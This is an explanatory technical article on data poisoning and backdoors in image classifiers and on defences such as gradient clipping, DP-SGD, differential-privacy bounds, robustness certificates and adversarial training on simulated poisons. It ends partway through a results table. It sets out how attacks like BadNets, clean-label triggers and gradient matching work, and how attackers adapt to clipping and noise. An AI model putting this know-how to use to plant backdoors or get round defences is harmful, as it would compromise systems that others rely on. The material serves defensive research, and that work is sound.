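# Defending deep networks against data poisoning by changing the training objective or pruning neurons

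## What does poisoned training data do to a network?

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples a machine-learning system learns from so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Deep networks are exposed to it because they need far more labelled data than most organisations can collect or check by hand. Developers therefore scrape pictures from the web, accept uploads from users and download public datasets with anonymous contributors. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that dataset builders often invite in the outsiders whom ordinary computer security keeps away from a system.

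A defender can search the dataset for altered examples and delete them before training. Two other kinds of defence work on the network itself. One changes how its weights are set, either during the original training or in a later repair, and the other removes the neurons responsible for the attack's effect. Both rely on assumptions about what poisoned data does inside a network, and most of the research on them concerns image classifiers.

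### Neurons, channels and loss

An image classifier takes a picture as a long list of numbers and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. In between, the numbers pass through layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the outputs, or activations, of layer $i$ as

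$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the biases and $\phi$ is the non-linear function.

Convolutional networks, long the standard kind for pictures, slide small blocks of weights called filters across the whole picture. Each filter gives one output at each position, and these outputs form a channel. A channel that responds to vertical edges responds to them wherever they occur. Researchers who study pruning (removing neurons, usually by setting their weights to zero) generally count a whole channel as one neuron because all its outputs come from the same filter.

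Training chooses the weights. A loss function scores how far the network's answer for an example lies from the correct label, and the aim is a set of weights $\theta$ that makes the average loss over all $N$ training examples small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $F(x_i,\theta)$ is the network's output for picture $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the label. Stochastic gradient descent lowers this average by drawing a small random batch of examples, computing the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moving the weights a short step the opposite way. It repeats this with new batches for thousands of steps.

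Training does not check whether an example is genuine. Every example contributes a gradient that changes the weights, and the gradient is largest where the network's current answer is badly wrong. Once the network classifies the ordinary pictures well, their gradients shrink, and the unusual examples it still gets wrong account for a large part of the weight updates. Deep networks also have enough capacity to fit almost any labelling. As Geiping, Fowl and colleagues point out in *Witches' Brew* (2020), if an attacker could add one picture with a false label to the training set, the victim's training would minimise the attacker's loss along with the ordinary one. A pattern that occurs only in poisoned pictures is even easier to exploit, because no clean example produces an opposing gradient.

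Poisoning attacks often need few images. CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs widely used in this research, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. A poisoning rate of 1% means 500 images, or one or two in a batch of 128. Many attacks need fewer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 pictures to a face-recognition set of some 600,000, and more than 90% of their attempted impersonations succeeded. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, needed to poison only three of the 12,454 pictures in another face dataset, an extreme case that they attribute partly to how alike face photographs are.

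### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, divides poisoning into three kinds by goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, so a routine accuracy test will often expose it.

Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one or a few particular test inputs without affecting its predictions on the rest. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a scanner that classifies pictures of luggage. The attacker wants the scanner to classify one particular bag as safe and can alter only a small part of the training set. The poisoned scanner performs normally on every validation picture, so nobody has reason to suspect it until that bag arrives.

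A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger, which is a pattern added to the input, and an output the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a sticker-sized image appeared on them. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note they had stuck on it, and the network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

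Targeted poisoning and backdoors suit different attackers. Targeted poisoning requires no tampering with the input at test time, but the attacker must pick the input in advance. A backdoor works on pictures the attacker has never seen, provided he can add the trigger to them. Defenses that look for an abnormal response to a trigger can't detect targeted poisoning, because it doesn't use one.

### Correct and incorrect labels

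The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to put the trigger on pictures from various classes and relabel them all as the target class. This is a dirty-label attack, and a person looking through the dataset may notice it, for example by seeing a truck labeled "bird". In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, and the attacker changes only the pictures, usually too slightly for a person to see. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by whether they alter labels, inputs or both, and classify most backdoor attacks as altering both.

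Correct labels make the attacker's work much harder. Zeng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, a rate of 0.05%. When the poisoned images had false labels, a patch trigger sent 88% of triggered test pictures to the attacker's class, compared with 2.6% when the same patch was added to correctly labelled pictures of that class. For a trigger blended across the whole picture, the figures were 78% and 1.4%. A patched picture of a bird already has wings and a beak that predict its label, so the network learns little from the patch, whereas on a truck labelled "bird" only the patch predicts the label. Zeng and colleagues found that the naive clean-label attack became effective only when they poisoned about 70% of the target class.

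Attackers have found ways around this. The trigger that Zeng and colleagues designed reached 97% with the same 25 images and correct labels. For targeted poisoning, the most influential workaround is gradient matching.

### Gradient matching

Poisoning is a nested optimisation problem. The attacker looks for changes to the training data that will cause the network to make the desired mistake after the victim trains it on them. Solving this directly means simulating the victim's training for every candidate change, which takes a great deal of computation for a deep network. Gradient matching avoids the simulation by requiring that, at single training steps, the poisons' training gradient point in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's objective.

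Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the attacker's loss, which is small when the network gives the target picture the wrong label that the attacker wants. After one ordinary training step of size $\alpha$, its value is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\rangle .$$

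The term in angle brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The victim then lowers the attacker's loss by lowering the training loss. Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for steps that are not too large. They measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between the gradients and ignore their lengths, which vary enormously during training.

The argument has a gap, which they acknowledge. The attacker aligns the gradients at the weights of a clean network trained beforehand, but the victim's weights start elsewhere and keep changing during training. Whether the alignment carries over is an empirical question, and in their experiment it did. The agreement between the gradients stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it turned negative after an early phase.

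The attack succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and no colour value changed by more than 16 steps out of 255. On a stricter benchmark that halved the permitted change, success fell to 45% on ResNet-18 and to 8% on VGG11, an architecture unlike the one used to make the poisons, though older attacks scored between 0% and 3% on these two networks. Crafting poisons with several architectures at once raised success on VGG11 to 35%. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the best earlier technique would have needed over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs. Their method took under four hours.

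### Five backdoors used as tests

Researchers tend to try their defences on the same few backdoor attacks. Five of them matter most here.

- BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, puts a small fixed patch on the picture and changes the label.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second image, such as a cartoon or random noise, faintly into the whole picture and changes the label.
- WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing to the picture and instead warps it very slightly, in a way that people rarely notice.
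- Narcissus, from Zeng and colleagues, is clean-label: its trigger is a faint pattern, computed to look to a network like the essence of the target class.
- Adap-Blend, by Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, is a form of Blend in which some triggered pictures keep their true labels, so that poisoned and clean pictures do not form separate clusters inside the network.

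### Two measures, and why each needs the other

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that receive the output the attacker wants. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them for a backdoor as two probabilities,

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}],$$

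where $f$ is the trained classifier and $T(x)$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added. Careful experiments leave pictures that already belong to the target class out of the second measure, since a correct answer on those would count as a success for the attacker.

Measuring a network's accuracy on clean data is not enough to detect a backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the poisoned networks had error rates on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a network trained on clean data, and some had lower rates. Yet they assigned the attacker's chosen label to more than 99.9% of images containing the trigger.

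Attack success rate alone is just as misleading as a measure of whether a defence works, because a defence can lower it by ruining the network. If a damaged ten-class network guesses at random, the attack success rate drops to about 10%, which makes the defence look almost fully effective. If the network answers "ship" to every picture and the attacker wanted "bird", the rate is zero. A useful defence must bring attack success down towards the level of a network trained without poisoned data (0.44% in Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment) while giving up little clean accuracy.

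Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. A clean-label backdoor puts all its poison into one class, and on a ten-class test, a loss of five points in that class lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. Zeng and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the target class by itself. Indiscriminate poisoning is simpler to measure, because the attack aims to lower clean accuracy itself.

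### Who controls what

A defence is usable only if the defender has the access it requires, which depends on who trained the network. *BadNets* first considered a user who outsources all of the training to another company. The company may add poisoned examples, change the training procedure or set weights by hand, and the user can do little more than check the accuracy of the finished network. Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who adds a few examples to the dataset and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still distinguishes poisoning, which influences the model only indirectly through data, from supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker directly changes the weights or the training procedure.

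*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, classes BadNets, Blend and Adap-Blend as attacks that need access only to data. BadNets was first described with an attacker who controls training, but anyone who can contribute labelled pictures can stamp a patch on some of them. Narcissus also needs only data. For WaNet, however, Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker fully controls training and delivers a finished model.

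*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 defence papers, groups defences by whether they apply before, during or after training. To use a training-time defence, the defender needs the training data and control of the training run, but does not need to know which examples are poisoned. A post-training repair requires the model's weights and, in most cases, a clean set (a small collection of examples that the defender trusts).

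| Who trained the network | What the attacker could alter | Training-time defence | Post-training repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender, on data from outsiders | Training data | Possible | Possible |
| An honest third party, on poisoned data | Training data | Out of the defender's hands | Possible, usually with a clean set |
| The attacker | Data, training procedure and weights | Useless | Possible, usually with a clean set |

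Nguyen and Tran set training-time defences aside because, as the last row notes, someone who receives a finished model can no longer protect its training. The methods in Wu and colleagues' benchmark divide the same way. Anti-Backdoor Learning works during training and takes only the poisoned dataset as input. Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation and I-BAU work after training and require clean examples.

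Having a clean set is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because someone who gathers data from strangers for lack of resources to check it must still find trusted examples. Abad and colleagues call the assumption standard in the literature, and even a defender whose training method doesn't need a clean set needs trusted pictures to measure clean accuracy.

Many users don't fit any single row of the table, because they download a network and then retrain part of it on their own data. A backdoor can survive this. Gu and colleagues took their poisoned detector for American traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting network had 74.9% accuracy on clean pictures, slightly better than one built the same way from an unpoisoned detector. With the trigger in the picture, accuracy fell to 61.6%. The neurons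 that had responded to the trigger on American signs still responded to it on Swedish ones.

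## Does limiting each example's gradient blunt poisoning, and can that be guaranteed?

A poisoned example influences a network only through the gradients it contributes during training. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) looked for a defence that would act on these gradients and work whatever the attacker's goal. If all kinds of poison distort the gradients in similar ways, a defender can limit the distortion without knowing which attack to expect.

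They looked for such distortions in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothes. In one experiment they blended coats into 100 pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added them to 10,800 clean training pictures. The poisoned pictures had longer gradients than the clean ones, and the two groups' gradients pointed in partly opposite directions. The difference in length was greater when they started from a network that had already learned the clean pictures and trained it further on the poisoned set, because the clean gradients had already shrunk.

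In another experiment, they put a white square on 1% of the pictures and labelled them "coat", much as in BadNets. The gradients of these pictures were also much longer at first, but the difference faded as the network learned the square. A defence that relies on unusual gradients therefore has to act early, before the network learns the backdoor.

Hong and colleagues define gradient shaping as any method that bounds the length of the gradients and reduces the difference in direction between poisoned and clean ones. Unlike a defense that drops the examples whose gradients stand out, gradient shaping keeps every example and doesn't require identifying the poisoned ones.

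### DP-SGD, step by step

To test the idea, Hong and colleagues used differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016 to stop trained networks from revealing details of individual training examples. Defending against poisoning similarly requires that no single example change the trained network much.

DP-SGD changes ordinary training in three places. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ examples in a batch and clips it, which means shortening it to a fixed length $C$ if it is longer and leaving its direction alone:

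$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert / C)}.$$

It then averages the clipped gradients, adds random noise $z$ and moves the weights by a step of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bar g_i + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2C^2}{B^2}\,I\right).$$

The defender chooses the clipping norm $C$ and the noise multiplier $\sigma$. Setting $\sigma$ to zero leaves clipping alone.

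Suppose a batch of 100 contains one poisoned example with a gradient of length 20 and 99 clean examples with gradients of length 1. The poisoned example supplies 20 of the 119 units of total gradient length, or about 17%. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of $C = 1$ reduces its share to 1%.

Adding up lengths understates the poison's effect, because clean gradients partly cancel one another. If the 99 clean gradients pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be about $\sqrt{99} \approx 10$ long, and the poison would push the weights twice as hard as all the clean examples together. Clipping reduces its push to a tenth of theirs. But clipping limits each example separately, so an attacker can compensate by adding more poisons. Ten poisons whose gradients all point in the same direction still have a combined push of length 10 after clipping.

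Noise is meant to help by disturbing the direction the poisons share, but it also disturbs the clean gradients. In a network with ten million weights, with $\sigma = C = 1$ and batches of 100, the noise vector has a length of about 32, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely cancels out over thousands of steps, but the network learns less from the same data.

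### Results by type of attack

Hong and colleagues measured the harm to the defender as relative accuracy loss, the fraction of the clean model's accuracy that is lost. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, a loss of 0.10 means accuracy falls to 81%.

The indiscriminate attacks targeted a linear classifier that distinguished dresses from coats, with poisons equal in number to 40% of the clean examples. Randomly flipped labels caused a relative accuracy loss of 0.028 in ordinary training and 0.011 with gradients clipped at $C = 4$. Adding noise as well as clipping made the result worse.

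DP-SGD didn't help against an attack that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published in 2017. Ordinary training lost 0.178, and training with $C = 2$ lost 0.217. Of the 4,320 poisons, 3,970 were copies of a single coat picture, and the rest were copies of two dress pictures. The classifier fitted these three pictures first and adjusted only slightly to the clean data afterwards. Clipping limits each example's gradient but not the combined effect of many examples, so thousands of small pushes in the same direction still add up. Hong and colleagues call the attack strong but unrealistic, and a simple search for duplicates would expose it.

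In the targeted poisoning experiments, the attacker used Poison Frogs, a 2018 clean-label attack by Shafahi and colleagues, and had full knowledge of the model. The victim first trained the model on clean data, then trained it further on a set that contained the poison, which makes the attack easier than when a network starts from random weights. The table gives results for a linear classifier on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

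| Poisons | Model and data | Defence | Attack success | Relative accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Linear, Purchase-100 | None | 46.6% | – |
| One | Linear, Purchase-100 | Clipping | 9.3% | Under 0.10 |
| One | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | None | 50.0% | – |
| One | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Clipping | 21.0% | 0.48 |
| One | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Clipping and noise | 21.2% | 0.15 |
| Several | Linear, Purchase-100 | None | 100% | – |
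| Several | Linear, Purchase-100 | Clipping | Over 94% | 0.01 |
| Several | Linear, Purchase-100 | Clipping and noise | 7.1% | 0.75 |

Clipping provided most of the protection against a single poison. The best result came from a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where clipping alone cut the attack's success to 1.3% with a relative accuracy loss of 0.04. In one Purchase-100 case, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean one under ordinary training and 1.1 times as long under DP-SGD.

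When the attacker could use several poisons, tighter clipping raised the average number needed for a success from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attack still nearly always worked. Strong noise stopped most attacks and raised that number to 27.5, but the classifier lost three quarters of its accuracy, which is too much for any practical use.

Hong and colleagues also tested DP-SGD for defenders who download a model and adapt it, using it in either the original training or the adaptation, but not both. When they used it only to adapt a linear classifier, one poison succeeded in 17.8% of cases and several poisons in 61.6%. With DP-SGD only in the original training, the success rates were 16.7% and 100%. A supplier who trains with DP-SGD therefore gives later users some protection, but an attacker can overcome it with an average of 3.5 poisons.

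### Gradient matching, and attackers who expect clipping

These attacks predate gradient matching, which uses hundreds of slightly altered pictures to push the weights in the direction the attacker wants. Geiping and colleagues tested noise as a defense against it on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures poisoned. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on clean pictures by more than 20 percentage points. They compare this to adversarial training, which protects against altered test inputs but also greatly reduces accuracy.

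An attacker who knows the noise level can anticipate the defence by including similar noise and clipping when computing the poisons, so that the gradients still match under the victim's training conditions. Geiping and colleagues describe even a naive version of this as a good baseline counter-attack.

To save computation, they clipped the gradient of the whole batch, whereas DP-SGD clips each example's gradient. In the batch of 100 described above, clipping the whole batch would shorten the poisoned and clean gradients by the same factor, so the poison's share would stay at 17%. The experiment is therefore good evidence about noise but weak evidence about per-example clipping. Geiping and colleagues justified their choice by saying that Hong's team had found noise to be the key factor, but that was true only of the attacks with several poisons. Even so, there is little reason to expect per-example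 clipping to do much better here, because gradient matching relies on 500 pictures whose gradients share a direction.

Other attackers can adapt to clipping as well. For a linear model, a poison's gradient is its input multiplied by a factor that reflects how wrong the model's answer is. Standard attacks make that factor large, and doubling it halves the number of poisons they need. Clipping removes this advantage, and *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) reports that many poisoning attacks do much worse as a result. The paper also presents a backdoor that remains effective under clipping because its gradients differ from clean ones in distribution rather than length.

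*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) covers backdoors more directly. In its experiments, DP-SGD reduced their effect by an amount that depended on the noise, the clipping norm and ordinary training settings such as the step size. The clipping norm mattered a great deal, and a defender who doesn't know the attack has no good way to choose it. With heavy noise, a small clipping norm and small steps, the suspected outcome was that the network could hardly learn the ordinary pictures but retained the trigger, which is striking and always looks the same. That would make sense because noise cancels out over many steps, and a pattern that pushes the weights in the same direction every time survives the averaging better than the varied features of real photographs.

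### What differential privacy proves

All these results concern particular attacks. Differential privacy also comes with a theorem that holds for every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $A$ and $A'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

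$$\Pr[M(A)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(A')\in S] + \delta .$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less one example can change the outcome. To apply this to poisoning, let $S$ be the set of models that give the attacker's chosen answer on a particular input. For a backdoor, that input is a picture with the trigger on it.

The definition covers one changed example, and repeating it covers $k$. Start from the clean dataset and replace one example at a time until all $k$ poisons are in place. Let $p_j$ be the probability that training ends in $S$ after $j$ replacements. Each replacement multiplies the bound by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds $\delta$, so

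$$p_k \le e^{\varepsilon}p_{k-1}+\delta \le e^{2\varepsilon}p_{k-2}+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}p_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

Researchers call this group privacy. Ignoring $\delta$, if an unpoisoned run would misclassify the target 1% of the time, ten poisons with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can raise this by a factor of at most $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, to 2.7%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the bound on the probability is 220. This guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ adds about 0.0002 to the bound in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

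For the same 1% starting point, the bound is informative only while $k\varepsilon$ stays below $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. That allows 46 poisons at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but only four at $\varepsilon = 1$. An informative bound for the 500 poisons in the gradient-matching experiments would require an $\varepsilon$ below 0.01, and so far more noise than the settings that already reduce accuracy too much.

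This theorem doesn't explain the protection that Hong's team measured, because they found it even in configurations that gave no meaningful privacy guarantee, and they didn't use DP-SGD's method for calculating $\varepsilon$. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), a paper on certificates against attackers who adapt during training, likewise says that differential privacy gives statistical guarantees only in some limited settings.

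The inequality can also be used to calculate a lower limit on $\varepsilon$ from the measured effect of an attack. If ten poisons raise the probability of some outcome from 1% to 50%, then, ignoring $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln(50)/10 \approx 0.39$. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* uses poisoning in this way to measure how private an algorithm is in practice. For a regression method that adds noise to the finished weights, the measured lower limit on $\varepsilon$ came within a small factor of the theoretical upper limit, so the theorem's pessimistic bound is mostly justified, at least in that case.

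### A theorem for ordinary gradient descent

Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much poison ordinary SGD tolerates with no defence added. They began with convex problems, such as linear classifiers, in which the loss has no misleading local minima. Let $\zeta_t$ be the amount by which poison changes the gradient at step $t$. After $T$ steps, the expected loss of the averaged weights $\bar w$ exceeds that of the best weights $w^*$ by at most

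$$\mathbb{E}[F(\bar w)] - F(w^*) \le \frac{5D(G+B')}{2\sqrt{T}} + \frac{2D}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\zeta_t\rVert ,$$

where $D$ limits the size of the weights, $G$ the typical size of an unpoisoned gradient and $B'$ the change at any one step. The first term shrinks as training continues, with or without an attack. The second is proportional to the average change that the poison makes. If the changes add up to no more than about $\sqrt{T}$, they cost nothing beyond the error that SGD would have anyway, up to a constant factor. Wang and colleagues also prove that no other algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

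By this inequality, clipping limits how much each poison can add to the expected loss. Suppose that no clean gradient is longer than $C$ and the defender clips at $C$. Replacing a clean example with a poison then changes one gradient by at most $2C$, so $k$ poisons, each used once, add at most $4DCk/T$ to the expected loss. Without clipping, a single poison could add any amount up to the limit $B'$.

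Deep networks aren't convex, and Wang and colleagues extend the result only to two-layer networks that distinguish two classes, with the first layer trained and the second fixed. They assume that the clean data would be separable, by a margin $\gamma$, in the feature space of an infinitely wide network. Their three theorems cover the following attacks, where $n$ is the number of training examples, each scaled to length 1, $d$ is the dimension of each input, and $m$ is the number of hidden neurons. The limits leave out constants and logarithms.

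| Attack | Limit for each example | Limit for the whole dataset | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs, correct labels | Change of $\gamma/\sqrt{d}$ | Total change of $\gamma^2\sqrt{n}$ | $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt{n})$ |
| Altered inputs, correct labels | Change of about $1/\sqrt{md}$ | May grow in proportion to $n$ | $1/(\gamma^2 n)$ |
| Randomly flipped labels | – | About $\sqrt{n}$ flips, for fixed $\gamma$ | $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt{n})$ |

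For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 224, so the last row allows a few hundred flipped labels at most. The conditions on the network are more demanding, because the hidden layer must have at least on the order of $1/\gamma^8$ neurons, which is 100 million for a margin of 0.1. The theorems also set an upper limit on the width, because small changes in the input can affect the output in more ways in a wider network.

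The limits on altered inputs are also tight. A CIFAR-10 picture has $d = 3{,}072$ colour values, so the first row allows each picture to change by less than 2% of its length, even if the margin were 1. But gradient matching with a limit of 16 steps out of 255 can change a typical picture by roughly 10%.

More fundamentally, the theorems bound only the average error on clean data, which targeted poisoning and backdoors leave almost unchanged. A network could therefore satisfy all these bounds and still contain a working backdoor.

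The experiments support the unusual upper limit on width. Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. As the networks got wider, accuracy kept rising with clean data, but with poisoned data it rose, levelled off and then fell. The researchers haven't proved that very wide networks must fail, and they leave open whether depth has a similar effect.

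### Certificates for a particular training run

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compute one for a given network, dataset and training procedure. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, tracks the range of values each weight could reach under any permitted attack, because trying every possible poisoned dataset is infeasible.

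At the start of training the range is a single number, the weight's initial value. For each batch, the method calculates the lowest and highest average gradient, $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, that the attacker could cause at that weight. It allows for poison in the current batch and for the effects of poison in all earlier ones. The new range runs from the lowest reachable value to the highest:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\,\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\,\Delta_L .$$

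Suppose a weight is between 0.50 and 0.52, its gradient is between −1 and 2, and the step size is 0.01. After the step, the weight is between 0.48 and 0.53. After training, the method checks a test input against all networks whose weights fall within the final ranges. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

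The method needs no clipping if the attacker can only make small changes to existing examples. If the attacker can insert anything, one example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, and the ranges would be unbounded. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip each example's gradient in this case. Clipping, which DP-SGD uses to weaken an attack, is necessary here to prove anything about the attack.

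The update rule can only widen the ranges. They become wider than any real attack could make them, because the calculation assumes the worst poisons for each weight separately, while a real attacker must choose one set for all the weights. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Larger networks also give looser guarantees, and classification into many classes is harder to certify than classification into two. The calculation typically takes less than twice the computing time of normal training.

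In the most realistic classification test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. They left out drusen, the rarest of the three abnormal classes, then retrained only the dense final part of the network with drusen scans added, in batches of 6,000. When the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels per batch were wrong, a fifth of the drusen scans. Because this limit applies to each batch, the total amount of poison can be large. But the attacker could affect only the retraining of the final part, which is much easier to certify than training a network from scratch.

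Backdoors were harder to certify against, because a certificate has to cover every trigger of the permitted size and this network was sensitive to small changes in its input even without poison. The guaranteed accuracy fell below 50% even when triggers could change each pixel by no more than 0.009.

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, offers guarantees that don't depend on gradients. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A poison can affect only the model whose part contains it. If the winning class leads by 200 votes, an attacker needs at least 100 poisons to overturn the result, because each changed vote narrows the lead by two. In a test with flipped labels on handwritten digits, Abstract Gradient Training never gave better guarantees than this scheme, which used 3,000 models. It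 beat randomised smoothing, a technique for linear models, only when few labels were flipped.

Later work has made certificates more general or more precise, mostly on small problems. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), the source of the privacy definition above, extends the 2024 method to the removal of training data and to private predictions. It also gives a slower way to calculate tighter ranges. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives lower and upper bounds on how well a linear classifier's prediction for a single test input withstands poisoning.

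Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid the loose ranges by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it completely finds the most damaging attack and guarantees that no worse one exists, for one fixed set of initial weights and one fixed order of the data.

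The method scales poorly. Sosnin and colleagues tested it on models with a single linear layer and at most 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver could identify the worst attack within an hour only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still produced valid but inexact guarantees. The earlier range-based methods guaranteed an accuracy of 0% in these experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets.

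## Does simulating poison, adding noise or dropping examples during training help?

DP-SGD lowers accuracy so much because it limits every kind of influence an example can have on the weights. Three later defences focus on targeted clean-label poisoning. Adversarial training against poisons creates mock poisons in every batch and trains the network to withstand them. EPIC drops examples whose gradients resemble few others in their class. Friendly noise slightly alters every training image so that the attacker's changes stop working.

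### Training on simulated poison

At every step, ordinary adversarial training looks for small changes that raise the loss on the training pictures and trains on the changed versions. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted the idea to poisoning. The attacker in this case wants to solve

$$\min_{x_p}\ \mathcal{L}\big(x_t,\,y_t,\,\theta(x_p)\big),$$

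where $x_p$ are the poisoned pictures, $\theta(x_p)$ the weights that result from training on them, $x_t$ the target picture and $y_t$ the wrong label the attacker wants for it. The defender can change the training pictures too, by some $\Delta$ from a permitted set $S$, and wants to keep the attacker's loss high:

$$\max_{\Delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x_t,y_t)}\Big[\min_{x_p}\ \mathcal{L}\big(x_t,\,y_t,\,\theta(x_p+\Delta)\big)\Big].$$

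The defender doesn't know the real target, so the objective averages over possible targets from the defender's own data. It nests training inside the attack and the attack inside the defence, which makes an exact solution hopeless for a deep network. Geiping and colleagues approximate it with a loop that repeats for every batch:

1. Put each picture at random into a poison part, with probability $s$, or otherwise into a target part.
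2. Choose a false label for the pictures in the target part, namely the commonest label in the poison part.
3. Run a few steps of a real poisoning attack, which alters the poison part so that training on it would push the network towards the false label.
4. Rejoin the two parts, with all the correct labels, and take an ordinary training step.

With $s = 0.75$ and batches of 128, about 96 pictures become poisons and 32 serve as targets. In the last step, the poisons push the weights towards misclassifying the targets, while the correctly labelled targets push the weights back. The simulated attack needs only 5 steps, compared with 250 for real gradient matching, partly because the defender can use the network's current weights, which a real attacker has to guess.

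The table shows how often several attacks succeeded against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, usually over 20 trials each. MetaPoison computes its poisons by simulating several steps of the victim's training. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisons in the network's internal representation, and Hidden Trigger is a clean-label backdoor. Where possible, the attacker knew about the defence and prepared the poisons on a network trained with it.

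| Attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Defender simulates the same attack | Defender simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
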